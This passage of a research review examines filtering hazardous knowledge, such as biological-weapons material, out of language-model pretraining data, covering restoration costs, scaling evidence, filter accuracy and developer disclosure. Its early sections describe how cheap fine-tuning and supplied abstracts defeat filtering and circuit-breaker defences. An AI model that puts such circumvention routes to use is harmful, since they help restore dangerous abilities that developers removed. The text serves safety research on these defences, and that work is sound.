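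The compute for such an attack is cheap either way. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs cost about $50. They treat the run as enough to recover the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an attack the models resisted. But O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

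O'Brien and colleagues expect the missing text to be the harder thing to obtain. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, so O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Text with real instructions for weapons might be even harder to collect. Getting data is much less of an obstacle for protein models, because most viral sequences are public.

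The estimate for a frontier model depends almost entirely on which experiment we extrapolate from. The table uses the frontier run from earlier (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about two trillion parameters) and Maiwald and colleagues' prices, which come to about $3.30 per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Assumed amount of fine-tuning | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens, as for medical loss after document filtering | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $4 |
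| 305 million tokens, as in the WMDP-Bio experiment | 3.7 × 10²¹ | $12,000 |
| 0.3% of pretraining compute, as in the larger protein models | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |

None of these is a forecast, and the first would probably restore little real knowledge. But the range shows that a large slowdown implies little about restoration. Even the highest figure is a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining, though it would deter many individuals.

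### What a model can look up or work out

A user may not need to restore the removed knowledge if the model can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool could supply the same kind of passage, which limits how much protection a slowdown in stored knowledge provides.

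The missing knowledge would matter most where no good written source exists, or where the model has to judge which source to trust. Without it, the model might also not know what to search for. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models replied that a cold is a lack of heat. That model was small, and a larger one with a search engine could correct such a mistake by reading one page.

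A model might also infer some of the missing material from other training data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score for ranking mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model's original score. After the same fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one, so the filter still had an effect. No comparable experiment shows how much a language model could derive about a filtered subject through long reasoning.

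Rathi and Radford reply that such reasoning gives safety classifiers more to examine. Searches also leave a record in the queries and the pages that the model retrieves. The argument is reasonable, but Rathi and Radford did not test it, and it holds only if the developer runs the model and can see what it does. Open-weight models most need filtering, but as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can centrally monitor them.

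Safeguards inside the parameters are harder to disable than external ones. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models no longer answered the questions correctly, even when given the abstract. But none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

A developer could also train a filtered model to refuse questions on the forget domain, including those that come with helpful documents. This requires the model to recognise a subject it has barely seen. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the baseline, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health ones. Rathi and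 Radford did not test refusal when the prompt contained medical documents.

### Restoring the subject for vetted users

If restoring the removed ability takes little compute, that is useful to a developer who wants to give the full ability to some users, such as vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. The developer already has the text it filtered out, so it could train the filtered model further on that text instead of pretraining a second model.

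Rathi and Radford support this with their finding that filtering works best early in pretraining, which they take to mean that a developer could add the text back fairly efficiently later. But that experiment varied when filtering began and did not restore anything. Fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence. They also cast doubt on Rathi and Radford's view that restoration would remain quite expensive for an adversary, at least when the adversary has the text.

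The protein experiment suggests that a restored model can be nearly as good as an unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues restored their 3-billion-parameter model, then trained it and the unfiltered model on the same laboratory measurements of viral and non-viral proteins. On held-out viral proteins, the two models' scores differed by at most 0.001. At 650 million parameters, restoration closed a loss gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins but raised the loss on non-viral ones by 0.011 to 0.026. A developer could probably reduce this small side effect by mixing permitted text into the fine-tuning data.

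Alternatively, a developer can train one model on everything and confine the dangerous subject to removable parameters. Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking and Roland and colleagues' modular pretraining are both meant to do this. This way, the developer gets both versions from a single training run and doesn't need to restore anything. With either approach, the developer has to protect the complete version from theft, because a thief would have the dangerous ability without needing the missing text or any fine-tuning.

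## Where is the scaling evidence thin?

Only a few published studies measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size. The largest language models in these studies have 7 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from harmless subjects used as proxies for dangerous ones.

### The studies so far

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) is the newest study and has the largest models. Marosi and Antal withheld training data for individual skills from models of chess, molecules and web text, among others, and measured how far behind the models fell. The table lists this study with the others that filtered pretraining data to suppress an ability.

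| Study | Filtered subject | Parameters | Number of sizes | Main measures | Tested filtering's trend with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction | "Medium", no figure given | 1 | Multiple-choice accuracy | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | 1 | Multiple-choice accuracy, resistance to fine-tuning | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish; biology | 64 million; 254 million | 1 for each subject | Loss | No |
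| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 6 | Loss, compute slowdown | Yes |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | At least 4 | Loss, ranking of mutations | Yes |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 4 | Loss, tokens needed to restore the ability | Yes |
| Marosi and Antal | Skills in chess and other domains; facts and subjects in web text | 9.7 million to 7 billion | At least 6 | Accuracy at equal general progress | Yes |

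Roland and colleagues also report a gap that widens with model size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but they were mainly interested in confining a subject to parameters that can be removed.

No published study appears to have used a token classifier to filter a whole subject out of the training data for a model larger than Rathi and Radford's, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Marosi and Antal come closest, having masked the loss on words that name a country's capital in some of their 7-billion-parameter models, but a simple rule can find those words without a classifier.

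Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, said in 2026 that two groups, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, wanted to study scaling laws for filtering but lacked the compute. He hoped they could start that year, perhaps in the second half. No results appear to have come out by late November. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, one compute-optimal training run costs about $20,000 at 7 billion parameters and $2 million at 70 billion. A scaling study needs several runs at each size.

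### Do the newer studies confirm the trend?

Glarou and Jaggi came closest to replicating Rathi and Radford's experiment, using the same forget domain and corpus. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions, but did not calculate a compute slowdown. Document filtering raised this loss above the baseline's by 1.39 at 113 million parameters, 1.24 at 224 million, 1.37 at 521 million and 1.27 at 1.03 billion. The gap did not widen, although compute grew about 83-fold.

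The slowdown could still have grown, because the baseline's loss was falling. For token removal, the gap itself grew, from 2.39 at the smallest size to 2.61 at 521 million parameters. It was 3.04 at the largest size, but the filter also removed more tokens there. These results fit Rathi and Radford's trend for token filtering, but support it less strongly for document filtering.

Marosi and Antal's experiments help explain why a gap would widen. Their main method is partial loss masking, in which the model trains on only a fraction f of the tokens that demonstrate a skill, such as a chess player's reply to check. They then compare models with equal background loss, meaning loss on everything else. In their formula, withholding the other tokens multiplies the odds of a correct response by

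(f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ),

where τ, the corpus support, is how much the rest of the corpus contributes to the skill, relative to the skill's own examples.

In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 in weak models to about 0.015 in strong ones. Examples of the skill mattered more as models improved, so a model trained without them fell further behind. At a given background loss, model size made almost no difference to this gap. Larger models have a wider gap because they reach a lower background loss, and Marosi and Antal offer this as the explanation for Rathi and Radford's result.

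The formula also implies a limit for any filter that misses some text. The table shows the odds of a correct response as a fraction of the baseline odds.

| Corpus support τ | Perfect filter (f = 0) | Filter that misses 2% (f = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| 0.015 | 1/68 | 1/29 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 1/50 |

With a perfect filter, the gap could keep widening as long as τ keeps falling, but with 98% recall, the odds would level off at one fiftieth of the baseline's. Extending a trend from small models could therefore overstate how far a large filtered model falls behind.

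It is unclear how general the formula is. Without any fitting, it worked well for replies to check and for capitals at 7 billion parameters, but it was off by a factor of 1.3 to 5.5 in the odds for six other skills. When Marosi and Antal instead fitted the response to withheld examples on web-text models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they predicted the delay of six skills at 7 billion quite accurately. That is encouraging for anyone choosing a filter from small experiments, but extrapolating from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters is a much smaller jump than extrapolating to a frontier model.

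### Range and repetition

Rathi and Radford's models span about three orders of magnitude in compute, and the largest used about a millionth as much as the largest training runs. Extending the trend in a straight line would overstate the slowdown if the gap between filtered models and the baseline levels off, or if suppression reverses once models can learn from the little text that the filter missed. It would understate the slowdown if filtered models have a higher loss floor than the baseline.

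The tests that varied the filter's threshold, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens, used only models with 521 million parameters, which use about a twelfth of the compute of the largest models. The tests of labelling errors went no larger. These tests may understate the harm from bad labels in larger models, since the disadvantage of coarse labels grew with scale. They may also overstate the harm from a strict threshold, if larger models make better use of the remaining text.

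Most of these studies trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs could skew a trend in either direction. Marosi and Antal trained two sets of 7-billion-parameter models with different random seeds. Measured in odds, the effect of withholding 70% of the capitals differed between the two sets by a factor of about 1.4. Errors at the smallest or largest model size distort an estimated trend the most.

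### The choice of subject and language

Medicine is a broad subject and very common in Rathi and Radford's corpus, while dangerous subjects are usually much rarer. A small unfiltered model would learn little about a rare subject, so filtering would appear to do almost nothing until the models were much larger. The medical results therefore probably overstate what filtering does for a rare subject in small models, and they are a poor guide to how fast the effect would grow in larger ones.

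Experiments on different subjects can also give very different numbers. After document filtering, Shilov and colleagues' 254-million-parameter model needed 85 million tokens of biology to match its baseline, or 92 million with the stricter filter. Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model needed about 120,000 tokens of medicine, roughly 700 times fewer. This is probably partly because Shilov and colleagues both pretrained and tested on Wikipedia, so their model had no new style to learn. Because experiments can differ this much, a trend with size can only be measured across models that share a subject, a corpus and a test.

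All the studies that filtered subjects from web text used mainly English. Casper and colleagues list the many languages on the internet as one obstacle to filtering at scale. A filter developed for English may miss the same subject in other languages, and larger models are probably better at transferring knowledge between languages. If so, English experiments overstate how well filtering holds up in a large multilingual model. Shilov and colleagues' experiment on Spanish and Marosi and Antal's on Chinese do not address this, because the language itself was the forget domain.

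### Training unlike a deployed model's

Rathi and Radford trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers usually train models for public use on far more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token. It was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 1,000 per active parameter, or 47 per parameter if all are counted. If 1% of such a corpus belonged to the forget domain and the filter had a recall of 98%, the model would train on about 4.8 billion forget-domain tokens that the filter missed. That is about one for every five active parameters, compared with one for every 250 parameters in the earlier compute-optimal examples.

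It is hard to tell which way this biases the trend. More text missed by the filter gives a model more chances to learn the subject, but Gu and colleagues found that extra training did not help a small model when the subject made up too little of the text. Longer training also improves the baseline, and in Marosi and Antal's account, general progress widens the gap whether it comes from more parameters or more text. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering can work beyond the compute-optimal ratio, at about 80 tokens per parameter, but their evidence covers only one model size.

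None of the language-model studies in the table put its filtered models through large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Nor did any test them as agents that use tools over many steps. Both are now a large part of developing a model. For example, Reflection AI generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for Beam. Such training could make a filtered model better at finding and using the missing information, so existing results probably overstate the protection in a deployed agent. But reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model that knows very little about a subject may produce few.

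### Knowledge and skill

Most tests of filtered models measure loss or factual recall, but a dangerous ability may depend more on skill. Rathi and Radford had their 1.8-billion-parameter models write free-form answers to common health questions. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be about a tenth as correct as the baseline's, and a quarter as relevant and coherent. Document filtering had a milder effect. These tests are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, but they cover only one model size.

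A skill can survive filtering if the model can work it out from other examples. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without any checks. When a check came up in a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games.

A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, each legal in only one of the positions. The filtered model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the one with 163 million did so in 78%. Models trained on all games did so in 93% to 97%. On this measure, the gap narrowed with size, contrary to the medical trend, partly because the unfiltered models had little room to improve. Still, the larger filtered model had clearly learned more of the skill than the smaller one, even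 though neither was trained on examples of it.

The results for programming were different. Marosi and Antal removed nearly all documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving 3% of the usual amount. Only 18% of the Rust functions it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. General programming knowledge evidently did not make up for not knowing Rust's own rules. When the filtered model was trained further on unfiltered text, it closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

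The medical trend may therefore overstate how much filtering affects skills that follow from general principles. It may be more accurate for skills that depend on specific details, and making a weapon presumably requires both kinds.

### How precise can a filter be?

Chen and colleagues tested filtering on the dangerous subjects themselves (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). They compared six ways of finding harmful documents. The first used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The second used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag, and the third used another version of that prompt. The fourth looked for documents that a model trained on harmful text predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The last two were a simple classifier based on pairs of words and a search for the names of particular hazards.

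Claude wrote the labelled documents used to test these methods, because none were available. Its answers to ordinary science questions served as the harmless documents, and its answers to questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, served as the harmful ones. On these documents, prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned small model reached 0.94.

The ranking did not carry over to pretraining. Chen and colleagues trained models on corpora filtered with the small classifier alone, with the small classifier plus the list of names, and with the small classifier followed by a check by the prompted model. Adding the names did not consistently help. Adding the prompted model made the filter useless, since the model trained on that corpus scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that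 real web documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A classifier's accuracy on test documents can therefore be a poor guide to how well it filters pretraining data.

The small classifier alone produced the result described earlier, cutting the model's margin over chance on WMDP by about a third. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the reduction was probably between 28% and 39%. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Of the harmless abilities the team tested, only mathematics gave noisy results, getting worse at some thresholds and better at others. The team did not report the model's parameter count, test whether the effect changed with scale, or try to restore the dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning.

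Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later gave a less favourable account on X. He wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on the models' abilities in those areas, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research could have improved the method, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic chose to rely on classifiers that check inputs and outputs, though Wei said filtering might suit other threats, such as knowledge of how to evade the controls placed on AI systems.

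O'Brien welcomed the account but asked for more detail. He wanted to know how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost for a given reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages. He asked whether Anthropic had tried to repair the damage by fine-tuning or had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which had prevented most of the damage in his own project. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

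The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues' filter was fairly broad, because for most of the corpus it relied only on a list of about 6,000 keywords, so its success is compatible with Wei's claim that very narrow filtering achieves little. They disagree over how much useful science a broad filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues' models lost too little knowledge of ordinary biology to notice, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model has much less advanced science to lose than a frontier model.

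Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that some spillover is hard to avoid. At each model size, both document filtering and token removal raised the loss on biology questions by roughly a quarter to a third as much as on medical questions. That proportion did not clearly rise or fall with size. They did not try O'Brien's remedy of replacing the removed documents with related harmless ones, which might have reduced the spillover.

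The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that filtering works better on broad knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier studies that filtering out a whole field of science can produce a lasting safeguard, while filtering for toxicity, refusal of harmful requests, or a niche scientific topic generally does not. They leave open whether filtering can work for offensive hacking, which is hard to separate from defending computer systems. Rathi and Radford measured their trend on medicine, which is the kind of subject where filtering works best.

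### What developers disclose

Developers of large models have data that could settle some of these questions, but they publish little of it. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright.

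OpenAI reused an existing filter to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, when it trained gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, according to its model card. Casper and colleagues report that a later study found this filtering ineffective. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, far more than any model in the table, so the finding could mean that filtering weakens with scale, but it could equally reflect a poor filter. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed and how much compute the filtering took, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

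Reflection AI gives more detail about training than most developers, but its account of safety filtering is one paragraph long. The company removed sexual content, other unsuitable content, and sensitive personal information from Beam's corpus, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training. The report gives no figures for how much text these filters removed and no comparison with an unfiltered model.
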